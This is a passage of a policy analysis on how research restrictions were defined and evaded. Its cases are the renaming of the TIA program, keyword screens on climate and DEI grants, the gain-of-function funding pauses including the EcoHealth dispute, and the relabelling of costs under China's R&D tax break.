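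The milder name didn't save the program, because both houses of Congress used that name in the restrictions they drafted that summer. beSpacific's *Limitations on Total Information Awareness Program Deployment* gives the House version, which would have let research continue but limited agencies' freedom to deploy the system or transfer parts of it to one another. The Senate version, in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), barred every federal agency from spending money on the research. Robert Popp of DARPA said in Nextgov's *DARPA seeks funding* (2003) that officials were "working the Hill" to save the program. The Senate largely won, and Senator Ron Wyden, a leading opponent, said "The lights are out" in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

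The ban became section 8131 of the *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658* (2003) gives its text, which has four main parts:

1. No money from "this or any other Act" may go to TIA.
2. TIA means the program under either of its names, "any successor program" at any federal agency, and the individual components that DARPA had developed.
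3. The ban does not apply to a program of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which a classified annex describes and the intelligence budget pays for.
4. Agencies may deploy those tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work that is wholly overseas or wholly against people who are not US citizens.

The drafters had clearly expected somebody to rename the program, and the second part would have covered a renamed copy at any agency. The negotiators from the two houses also ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately. They listed the few projects DARPA could keep, on subjects such as wargaming, early signs of biological attack, and foreign speech and text, and stated that these were not components of TIA.

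### What continued, and what Congress had allowed

Shane Harris revealed in *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, February 2006) that two of the program's most important components had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA). ARDA was a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.

One component was the prototype that tied TIA's tools together. Sharkey's employer, Hicks & Associates, had won a $19 million contract to build it in 2002. After Congress acted, Sharkey wrote to subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that they would now describe the work as "Basketball". Another employee reminded staff that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion." The other component, Genoa II, was software to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks. It became "Topsail", and the contractor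 SAIC received $3.7 million for it as late as October 2005.

The same work continued under new names, often under the same contracts. The only change Harris mentions is that ARDA may have dropped or scaled back the prototype's privacy protections, an outcome TIA's critics had not wanted.

Officials may not have evaded the law, although Harris's statement that Congress had stopped TIA "in name only" suggests that they did. The statute exempted "analysis, and collaboration tools", which fits Topsail's stated aim of developing "decision-support aids for teams of intelligence analysts and policy personnel" well. The public can't check whether the classified annex covered Basketball and Topsail, but if it did, Congress had authorized their funding and ARDA broke no law by paying for them. The exemption referred to the annex for fiscal year 2004, so the legality of SAIC's 2005 contract may depend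 on later classified budgets. Harris acknowledged that people already knew parts of TIA had survived in the intelligence budget. His article added which projects had moved, where they had gone and what their new names were.

A breach of the fourth part, on deployment, would have been more serious. The NSA was then being criticized for eavesdropping on people inside the United States. Harris's documents did not show that the NSA had used TIA's tools for this. Popp denied that it had done so as part of his research, but would not say whether it could have used the tools separately.

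The exception probably gave the work its legal basis, but the code names made it harder to check whether the work stayed within that exception. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing that February, Wyden asked whether TIA projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence and the director of the FBI both said they didn't know. Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, offered to answer in closed session.

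### "Climate change" in grant summaries

In 2017 many climate scientists changed their wording although nobody had formally restricted it. NPR's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping To Stave Off Funding Cuts* (2017) counted new National Science Foundation (NSF) awards with "climate change" in the public title or summary, and WBUR, a station that carried the story, put the fall that year at 40%. The number of awards mentioning "extreme weather" or "environmental change" rose slightly. Four researchers told NPR anonymously that they had removed "climate change" from proposals or summaries, or had advised students who did. Some scientists said that NSF program officers suggested the rewording after approving a project. A coordinator at an Energy Department laboratory e-mailed one researcher asking them to remove "global warming" and "climate change" from an abstract.

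But none of the scientists had seen evidence of political interference in who won NSF grants, and use of the phrase had been falling for years. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, pointed out that in NPR's data, awards using the phrase fell by about a third under President Obama, from 783 in 2009 to 520 in 2016. The 40% figure therefore combines the effect of renaming with that of whatever had caused the earlier decline.

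The fall after 2023 was much steeper. Grist counted 889 NSF awards mentioning "climate change" in 2023 and 148 in 2025, a drop of 83% (Grist reports 77%). NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) together made about 25% fewer new awards in 2025 than in the previous decade. A 25% cut alone would have left about 670 of the 889. The rest of the fall must come from rewording, NSF rejecting climate projects more often than others, or scientists not proposing them. Grist's count doesn't show how much each contributed.

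### The word lists of 2025

The best-known list began in Congress. In October 2024 staff working for Senator Ted Cruz on the Senate Commerce Committee reported on 32,198 NSF grants and called 3,483 of them questionable for promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or neo-Marxist ideas. According to ProPublica, they found these grants by searching project descriptions for 699 terms, including "women" and "diversify". Two NSF officials told NPR (2025) that by February 2025 the agency was searching its existing grants for hundreds of terms. NSF later told a court that it had taken its search terms directly from the Cruz report, according to the University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026). The New York Times (2025) reported that many of the awards NSF terminated were on Cruz's list of grants.

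NIH gave many researchers a chance to keep their funding by rewriting. Under its staff guidance of March 2025, quoted in *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026), officials were to ask for a new version with "the DEI language removed" if an award contained DEI-related language but did not support DEI activities. A federal court struck down the directives in June 2025, but that December NIH introduced software that reportedly checks applications against at least 235 terms. In 2026 the agency's reviews were still delaying funding and forcing scientists to rewrite proposals, according to Government Executive's *'Highly problematic for a thousand reasons'* (2026).

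NIH and NSF canceled or suspended 7,840 grants in 2025, according to a figure from the journal *Nature* cited in *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026). In the report's own survey of 4,003 researchers, 8% had lost a federal grant that year.

### How much of the research changed

Counts of words in new grants can't show whether the research changed. For instance, the BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* reports a fall in diversity-related words in new NIH awards, but these awards fund different projects from the earlier ones. Xie and colleagues used a better method, comparing two descriptions of the same project. They could do this because NIH issues many grants one year at a time and publishes a summary each year.

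Of 5,461 continuing projects whose 2024 summary contained at least one of the 235 terms, 39.7% had a 2025 summary with none of them. A year earlier the figure was 0.08%. The later NIH issued the money, the more likely the terms were to be gone, which is consistent with reviews holding up payment until someone edited the summary.

Three people then compared the old and new versions of 70 project summaries that no longer named a racial or ethnic group. They found that only the wording had changed in 20, less than a third. In 49, the edit had also altered a stated aim, outcome or treatment concerning the group, and one summary was entirely new.

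It is harder to tell whether the other scientists reframed their work or redirected it. Xie and colleagues checked clinical trials linked to projects that had dropped a group's name from their summaries. In 45 cases, the trial's rules for admitting patients had named the group, and in 38 of these they still did in September 2026. The rules had changed in the other seven (16%), compared with 5% of cases where the project's summary was unchanged. The numbers are small, but most of these trials seem to have carried on as before, and a few may have been redirected.

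In 2003 a congressional staff member sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly on sexual behavior and drug use, that a conservative lobbying group said it had compiled. NIH defended all the grants and canceled none. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) surveyed the scientists involved, and 82 of them, about half, replied. Of these, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words from titles and abstracts, often on the advice of NIH staff. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one explained. Another 7% had "reframed" studies, and 17% had dropped them. Reframing sometimes changed the research itself, as when one scientist switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying married heterosexual couples.

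In Kempner's survey, 51% of scientists changed their wording, close to the 55% who told SciOPS more recently that they had edited keywords in proposals. A smaller but substantial group in Kempner's survey changed their research.

Word lists can also affect research that nobody screens, such as the working papers economists post without government approval. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) compared papers from US universities that depend more on federal money with papers from those that depend less. After early 2025, the share of papers using a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the more dependent universities. About half of this decline came from papers whose main question concerned one of those subjects, so the change went beyond vocabulary. The effect was smaller and could have been due to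 chance when Rohner and colleagues classified each economist only by their own university.

Rewording did little to protect projects whose subject was the target. Of the NIH awards that named sexual and gender minorities, 47% appeared at some point on a public list of terminations, compared with 5% of all awards. Differences in how many listed words the awards contained explained little of this gap. Most of the terminated awards may since have been reinstated, largely because of court orders.

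### Wrong flags and missed work

A keyword screen can produce both false positives and false negatives. For *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger read 100 random grants from Cruz's list and judged that 40 were woke science, 40 were not and 20 were borderline. One of the 40 wrongly listed grants was for a study of beetle horns that mentioned "cis-regulatory" genes and a diversity of body forms. House Science Committee Democrats' *Defending Hidden Figures* found another wrongly flagged project, on "female" leopard seals.

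Such double meanings were the less common problem. About 90% of the blogger's false positives were proposals on other subjects that ended with a sentence promising, for example, outreach to women or minorities. NSF requires every proposal to describe its benefits to society, a rule that Congress backed in a 2010 law, and many applicants had used outreach to meet the requirement. A later administration then searched for the words they had written to suit their funder. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, told Grist that his team had promised NSF in late 2024 to consult a diverse group of farmers. A few months later NSF asked them to write "all American farmers" instead, and approved the grant. An Agriculture Department scientist described a project on growing plants without soil that lost its funding because it carried the code "CC", for climate change, which had been added only to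 please the Biden administration.

Rohner and colleagues' study of economics papers provides estimates of both kinds of error. An earlier version covered 14,412 papers, of which 5,477 had a listed word in the abstract. Only 1,991 used one in connection with gender, race or the environment. The other 3,486, or 64% of the flagged papers, mostly used words such as "equity", "bias" and "race" in other senses or discussed economic inequality. The later version estimated the misses by identifying papers by topic without using the list. Among papers from before 2025, the list caught 85% of those on gender or race but only 25% of those on the environment.

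| Screen | Flags that were wrong | Other work wrongly flagged | Targeted work missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz's terms, NSF grants | 40–60% | About 5–7% | Unknown |
| Word list, economics papers | 64% | 28% | 15% (gender or race), 75% (environment) |
| NIH's minority-health category, after the group's name was gone | Unknown | Unknown | 85% |

The first row assumes that Cruz's staff missed nothing, since nobody checked a sample of the other 28,715 grants. It also shows why a fairly low rate of false alarms can still produce a poor list. If about 30,000 grants don't belong on the list and a screen flags 5% of them, it makes 1,500 mistakes, roughly the number of grants it was meant to find.

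The last row concerns how NIH counts its spending, using software that reads grant documents and sorts projects into more than 300 categories. Xie and colleagues examined projects in the minority-health category whose trials and articles from before 2025 showed research on a racial or ethnic group. Of the 67 projects whose summaries were unchanged, 66 stayed in the category, compared with 3 of the 20 whose summaries no longer named the group. The other 17 had $10.5 million in funding in 2025, and for 10 of them both reviewers found later public records that still showed research on the group.

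Careful reading fixes the first kind of error much more easily than the second. The blogger needed an hour for 100 grants, and estimated that one person could have checked the whole list in less than a working week. Whoever edited the NIH summaries also understood context. They removed terms from 2.4% of the summaries that used them only in an innocent sense, such as "a minority of cells", and from 40.6% of those that used them in the listed sense. But when the reviewers read the 70 rewritten summaries on their own, they judged that 63 no longer described minority-health research. Better software would probably have classified them the same way. An inspector looking for banned AI research in project summaries would have the same difficulty.

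Some mistaken terminations had little to do with the words in the project. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* (Jaramillo and Harkness, 2026) found that 323 of 405 terminated or frozen doctoral fellowships did not focus on DEI or on sexual and gender minorities. But 269 of the 405 belonged to a program with "Diversity" in its name, which differed from the ordinary program only in which students it was for. Those students could be researching Alzheimer's disease or the immune system.

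### Who changed the names, and how outsiders found out

| Case | Who changed the wording | What exposed the change |
|---|---|---|
| TIA, after 2003 | The contractor and the new sponsor | Leaked e-mails, officials, and old descriptions in new contracts |
| Climate grants, 2017 | Applicants, sometimes on program officers' advice | Word counts in a public database, and interviews |
| NIH grants, 2025 | Unknown for each summary, but at NIH's request | Earlier summaries and records kept for other purposes |

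The people who renamed TIA's components changed very little else. A Defense Department document described Basketball as a "prototype system for early warning and decision-making", a phrase copied from the original TIA contract. Topsail's description repeated Genoa II's almost verbatim. Anyone with both sets of documents could match the old and new names. But Harris also needed sources inside the intelligence agencies, and the name "Topsail" had become public only two weeks earlier, when two officials gave it to Newsweek, according to *TIA Reboots* (2006).

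With the NIH grants, the description had changed, so comparing texts could show that somebody had edited a summary but not whether the research was the same. To find out whether it was, Xie and colleagues needed trial registrations and articles, which the reviews did not cover. NIH's public database does not keep the earlier text or the date of an edit, so somebody who looked only at the current record would see no sign of the change.

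Rewording is also becoming easier. *GrantCheck* describes an AI tool for fitting grant applications to the new language restrictions. Researchers rarely seem to change the words back. In records for fiscal 2026, only 3 of 200 projects that had dropped a group's name had restored it, more than a year after the court struck down NIH's directives. Austin Becker, who studies how ports can withstand storms and floods, replaced "climate" with "coastal resilience" during the first Trump administration and told Grist, "We've kind of just stuck with that ever since."

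## The gain-of-function pause: a restriction defined by expected results

A keyword screen misses research whose authors avoid the keywords. In October 2014 the US government restricted some research on viruses with a definition that depended much less on vocabulary. It stopped releasing new money for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, whatever the researchers called them. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases that coronaviruses cause.)

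People usually call the paused research "gain-of-function" research, but the pause covered only a small part of what that term includes. In a November 2014 Q&A, the U.S. Government (2014) defined the term as "any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity".

The gain-of-function pause is probably the closest precedent for a government halting a line of research by defining which work had to stop, although it only cut funding and did not ban the research.

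The argument had started in 2011, when laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands revealed that they were trying to make the lethal H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Infowarrior's *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a mailing-list copy of a New York Times report, describes the accidents that intensified the argument in 2014, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exposed its own workers to anthrax and sent a deadly flu virus to a laboratory that had asked for a mild one. The government expected to have a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took more than three.

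### What "reasonably anticipated" meant

The announcement by the U.S. Government (2014) covered projects that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make any of the three kinds of virus more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It exempted tests of natural viruses unless the tests were likely to have either effect.

Part of this definition was a list of viruses. Projects on any other virus were outside the pause, however dangerous the result might be, and so was work on isolated genes or computer models. Anyone could check these points by reading a proposal. The words "reasonably anticipated" were harder to apply because they required predicting the results.

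Several people made that forecast. NIH first picked out 18 projects that might be covered, then wrote to ask the scientists in charge to assess their own work. In the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Meeting Minutes* (2014), an official named Dennis Dixon described the next steps at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funded most of this research. Each case went from the program officer to an internal committee, then to the NIAID director's office, and finally to the director of NIH.

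Other agencies decided for themselves whether the pause covered their research. An internal board at the CDC decided that none of the CDC's projects fell under it. The Department of Agriculture reached the same conclusion about its bird flu research, partly because the work used poultry and the pause's definition referred to mammals.

The forecast had to come before the funding, and therefore usually before the experiment. Dixon said that NIAID relied on evidence from previous studies. This is sensible, but it works best for experiments that resemble earlier ones. When nobody has tried anything similar, there is little evidence that a dangerous result is likely, even though that may be when caution is most useful. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall said in Scientific American that because viruses mutate all the time, it is hard to say how much deliberate change would "reasonably" lead someone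 to expect a more dangerous virus.

The test was also easy to confuse with a test of intent. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes the pause as applying where "the intent of the research" was to make a virus more dangerous, but the announcement did not mention intent. Suppose a group wants to know why a flu virus resists a drug, and experts think the work will probably also make the virus spread more easily. Because the group doesn't intend that result, the work would be exempt under a test of intent, but the pause as announced would cover it.

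### How many projects stopped

The number of affected projects rose from 18 to 21, according to Francis Collins, then director of NIH. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, a summary of press reports from December 2017, reports that ten of the 21 had received exceptions, all for work on influenza or MERS. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Discover noted that the end of the pause might come too late for some of the other 11 projects, because the research was out of date.

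The pause was also weaker for grants than for contracts. The government stopped ongoing contract work, but until scientists with grants needed new money, it only asked them to pause.

The pause stopped some research, at least for a while, and some of the affected scientists redirected their work. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the preparedness agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes two bird flu projects whose money went to other research within the same awards. NIH referred both for review in 2018 and released the money for the original experiments in 2019, more than four years after the pause began. The title of one project, "Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals", did not hide its subject. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* (2017), Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the H5N1 studies that had started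 the controversy, said his team would now propose experiments it had been unable to do.

### The policies that followed

The government has rewritten the definition several times since 2014, changing both what it covers and who applies it.

| Policy | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals | The funding agency |
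| 2017 framework | Enhanced versions of pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | The funder refers projects to an HHS review group, then decides |
| 2024 policy | Pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, plus a wider class of research that could be misused | The scientist and institution first, then the funder and its department |
| 2025 executive order | Work on any infectious agent or toxin that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, with serious consequences for society | Agencies suspend possible cases until a new policy exists |
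| 2026 policy | Much the same outcomes, but a "substantial risk" of one is enough | The scientist attests, the institution certifies, an independent body reviews, and the funder decides |

The 2017 framework dropped the list of three viruses but set strict requirements. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) explains that an expert panel had to assess each qualifying proposal before HHS considered it. However, the panel reviewed only four projects over the life of the framework. It accepted the two bird flu projects, with changes, and found the relevant parts of the other two unacceptable.

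Four is a small number, and the panel could review only what the funding agency sent it. Few projects may have met the definition, or NIH may have read it narrowly. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) thought the wording was part of the problem, because its emphasis on pathogens that were likely "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could lead officials to overlook some relevant research. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out in the New York Times that Covid kills a small share of the people it infects but did enormous damage because it is so contagious.

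The 2024 policy answered some of this criticism. It also replaced the term "gain of function", which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health calls "somewhat vague", with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". More studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of tighter rules, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but wanted more public information about risky projects.

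The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to replace it within 120 days and brought back the older name as "dangerous gain-of-function research". In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy, and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

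Meanwhile, officials had to decide which existing projects to suspend. NIH's leaders asked NIAID for every project that could potentially meet the new definition. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH complained that NIAID's staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which projects actually met it and shortened the list. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. Specialists had routinely made such judgments in 2014, but in 2025 NIH treated this one as a mistake because the order postponed the final decision until a new policy was in place.

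A Chinese account of the controversy, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics found this odd because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension also covered some antibody research.

The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, finally appeared in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that only "could potentially" have such an outcome may go ahead after an independent body confirms that it isn't the prohibited kind.

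Whether research is banned or reviewed therefore depends on the difference between "substantial risk" and "could potentially", but the policy defines neither phrase. It does define "has the potential" to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated" in almost the same words, so the new policy still depends on a forecast of results.

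Such a forecast can depend heavily on whether experts assess a single experiment, a grant or a whole project. Suppose a project consists of 20 experiments, each with a 2% chance of producing a more dangerous virus. An expert might fairly call this result unlikely for any one experiment, but the chance that at least one of the 20 produces such a virus is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If four grants each paid for five of the experiments, the chance for each grant would be only about 10%. Scientists could make the risk look smaller by dividing the work among grants, without changing or misdescribing any of it.

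Every lead scientist now has to state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition, and the institution has to certify the answer. The independent body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If one is false, the scientist or institution can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding. Much of this was still not in place months later. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all flagged projects paused until the guidance and the review body were ready. The body was due within 90 days, in October, but in early December ASPR was still promising details "at a later date" on its page.

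Lipsitch was less enthusiastic this time. He said in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology was more worried that they would be too restrictive, and warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that broad categories would impede infectious disease research.

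### The EcoHealth dispute

The best-known dispute about the 2014 definition concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied diseases spreading from animals to people. In 2014 NIH gave it a grant called "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence", and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Part of the work involved altered bat coronaviruses related to the SARS virus. These were only distant relatives of the virus that causes Covid, so the dispute about the definition is separate from the one about the pandemic's origin.

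In May 2016, NIAID wrote to EcoHealth that the grant might include research covered by the pause. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied that it did not. In July NIAID agreed, concluding that a more dangerous virus was not "reasonably anticipated" because the added material came from viruses only distantly related to SARS and published work had found that similar altered viruses were less harmful. It required EcoHealth to stop and report the result if any altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original strain. The Intercept, which obtained many of the grant documents through a lawsuit, reported in November 2021 that Daszak had proposed much of this condition himself.

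In one later experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, disclosed this in an October 2021 letter to Congress and accused EcoHealth of failing to report the result promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had described the experiment in an April 2018 progress report.

NIH's position, set out mainly in its July 2016 decision and Tabak's letter, was that the work never met the official definition. Tabak said that the result in the mice was unexpected and that the researchers had not been aiming for it. He also argued that the project did not qualify under the 2017 framework because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, had gone further in May 2021, telling the Senate that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute.

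**The critics**, including Senator Rand Paul and Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argued that the work plainly fell under the 2014 announcement. They relied on the announcement's text, a 2017 paper from the Wuhan institute that acknowledged NIH's support, and, later, EcoHealth's own progress reports. In their view, the sicker mice confirmed what a reasonable expert should have foreseen.

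NIH could argue that "anticipated" means more than "possible", and that the best available studies suggested the opposite result. Critics could answer that NIAID would hardly have required a stopping rule unless it thought the result might happen. The word "reasonably" in the definition doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify a probability. And if "unexpected" only means that the researchers were not aiming for the result, it describes their intent, which was not part of the definition.

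They also disagreed about what "gain of function" meant. Under the broad definition in the government's own questions and answers, altering a virus in a way that makes it more harmful counts. When asked at a House hearing in May 2024 whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, Tabak said it depended on the definition and added, "If you're speaking about the generic term, yes, we did."

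Fauci's flat denial was therefore misleading to anyone who took the term in its ordinary sense. NIAID's 2016 decision is easier to defend, because its forecast could have been reasonable at the time even though one result proved it wrong. But officials based the forecast partly on assurances from EcoHealth, which wanted the money, and nobody independent reviewed it. In January 2025 HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years over its monitoring and reporting of the work, but did not settle the question about the definition.

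The 2026 policy would make part of this argument unnecessary. Because it also covers research that "achieves" a prohibited outcome, a scientist who produces one unexpectedly must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. People could still disagree about whether serious harm to society could follow.

### Is expert review harder to escape than a word list?

Defenders of case-by-case review can concede that it is slow and open to argument, but reply that nobody can escape it by changing a project's name. The record mostly supports them. EcoHealth's grant title referred to the risk of viruses emerging in nature, but NIAID flagged the project because its staff knew what the scientists planned to do. A search for "gain of function" in project titles would have missed both this project and the bird flu project on transmissibility. There is no well-documented case of a scientist getting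 a project past the 2014 pause merely by retitling it, although a successful case would be hard to find.

Review also produced fewer absurd results than the keyword screens of 2025, at least while specialists were in charge. NIH started with 18 projects and discussed each one in detail with the people running it. In 2025, NIH suspended projects that might qualify without letting its specialists narrow the list, and those projects included a lot of tuberculosis research. Most of the benefit seems to come from the specialists' judgment, and a definition based on expected results is much less useful when officials apply it without that judgment.

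EcoHealth kept its funding by persuading NIAID that a dangerous result was unlikely. Whether or not that was right, a determined applicant could make the same case by citing the most reassuring earlier studies, comparing the new virus with a more dangerous original, or stressing how uncertain the outcome is. This kind of reframing is harder to detect than a new title or changed wording, because the applicant usually knows more about the experiment than the reviewer does. A ban on research expected to make general-purpose AI more capable would invite the same arguments. Audits would be of limited help, because an auditor who disagrees with a forecast has not shown that it was dishonest.

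The officials who first judged these projects had a conflict of interest because, as in the Pentagon's tests of military relevance, they worked for agencies that had chosen to fund them. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture cleared their own research. The U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a Senate committee approved in September 2025, would instead create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board. An independent board would reduce the conflict of interest, but its members would still need the scientists to explain what they expected to happen.

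Expert review is also practical only while there are few cases. An ethical assessment that NIH commissioned during the pause concluded, according to Discover, that most projects would be neither clearly necessary nor clearly too dangerous, and that decisions about them would be difficult. NIH could discuss 21 such projects at length but not thousands, so a larger program would need a quicker first test to choose which ones the experts read. In 2014 that test was a list of three viruses, and under the 2026 policy it is mostly the scientist's own written answer.

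Scientists could also avoid the definition by finding another source of money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from rules on certain listed agents and toxins. The 2026 policy requires institutions with federal life sciences funding to report relevant work that other funders support, but this duty does not apply to companies that take no federal money.

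## Numerical limits: China's research tax break and US chip export rules

Officials who applied the 2014 virus pause had to forecast what an experiment would produce. With a numerical limit, officials only have to measure a quantity and compare it with the limit. But people can get past a limit by misreporting the quantity or by changing their product. When China offered lower taxes to companies that spent enough on research, many reported other costs as research. When the United States limited the performance of AI chips sold to China, Nvidia designed new chips that fell just outside the limits and reported their performance accurately.

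### A tax break for research spending

China's InnoCom program lowers the income tax of companies that qualify as high-tech. After a reform in 2008, these companies paid 15% of their profits in tax instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, a company had to spend at least a certain share of its sales on research:

| Annual sales | Minimum research spending |
|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million) | 6% of sales |
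| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% of sales |
| Over 200 million yuan (about $30 million) | 3% of sales |

It also had to employ enough graduates and researchers, earn most of its revenue from high-tech products, and pass a special audit. Economists call a threshold like the one for research spending a "notch", because crossing it changes the tax on all of a company's profit. A large company that spent 2.9% of its sales on research paid the full rate, while one that spent 3% could pay the lower rate.

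*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Many companies reported research spending at or slightly above each threshold, a pattern known as *bunching*. Without the tax break, roughly as many companies should have been just below each threshold as just above it.

The tax break almost certainly caused this. Small companies bunched only at 6%, medium ones only at 4%, and large ones only at 3%. Large foreign-owned companies did not bunch before 2008, when they already had low tax rates, but started to bunch at 3% after the reform ended those rates.

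To estimate how much reported research had increased, the economists fitted a smooth curve to the companies too far from a threshold to be affected by it. They used the curve to predict how many companies would have reported each level of research near the threshold if it hadn't existed. In 2011, average reported research in the affected range was about 25% higher than predicted for large companies, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones.

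### How the economists detected relabeled costs

Bunching alone can't show whether companies did more research or only reported more. To find out, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese companies report research as part of their administrative expenses, which also include office equipment, business travel and the salaries of administrative staff. A company that hires more scientists has no particular reason to cut its travel budget. But if it reports a sales trip as research, its reported research spending goes up and its other administrative costs go down by the same amount.

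Other administrative costs fell sharply at each threshold. For large companies, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify for the tax break. It was 1.3% for medium companies and 1.4% for small ones. When the economists tested each group at the other groups' thresholds, they found no drop.

A hypothetical company with sales of 300 million yuan would need to report 9 million yuan of research, but it would normally spend only 6 million.

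| Million yuan | Without the tax break | With the tax break |
|---|---|---|
| Real research | 6 | 7 |
| Other costs reported as research | 0 | 2 |
| Reported research | 6 (2% of sales) | 9 (3% of sales) |
| Reported other administrative costs | 18 (6% of sales) | 16 (5.3% of sales) |
| Profit before tax | 30 | 29 |
| Tax | 7.5 | 4.35 |
| Profit after tax | 22.5 | 24.65 |

The company spends an extra 1 million yuan on research, relabels 2 million yuan of other costs as research, and ends the year 2.15 million yuan better off. If it had spent the whole 3 million on research, it would have gained only 0.45 million yuan that year. Relabeled costs make up 2 million of the 9 million yuan it reports as research spending, or 22%.

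An auditor who saw only this company's tax return could not tell that anything was wrong, since plenty of honest companies spend 5.3% of their sales on administration. The drop shows up only in averages across many companies, so the method can measure how common relabeling is without proving that any particular company did it.

Even the average drop in administrative costs does not prove relabeling. Companies that joined the program differed from those that stayed out, and some may have actually cut administrative costs to pay for research, or begun to count research they had previously overlooked. The economists therefore built a model in which each company decides how much research to do, how much to relabel and whether to join. They adjusted it until the simulated companies resembled the real large ones. In the best-fitting version, relabeled costs made up 24.2% of reported research on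 average, ranging from about 4% at the tenth percentile of companies to 42% at the ninetieth.

This figure is close to the quarter implied by the drop in administrative costs, but the two aren't independent because the economists used that drop to fit their model. Their other estimates hardly changed when they assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine. The figure is the best measurement of relabeling in any of the cases here, though it covers costs in company accounts, not the content of research projects.

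It also means that about three quarters of the reported research was real. The typical company that joined increased its actual research by about 16%, so the government got some of what it wanted even though the numerical limit was imperfect.

### Why the companies did not misreport their sales

A company could also have qualified by misreporting its sales. Understating them would have made its research spending look like a larger share of sales, while overstating them could have moved the company into a larger size group with a lower threshold. For example, a company with sales of 195 million yuan needed to spend 7.8 million yuan on research, but if it had claimed sales of 201 million, it would have needed only about 6 million.

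Chen and colleagues looked for both tricks and found neither. They suggest two reasons. Under China's value-added tax, the authorities have invoices for transactions between companies, so a false sales figure might not match the customers' records. Managers also had little wish to understate their sales, because sales were a measure of their performance.

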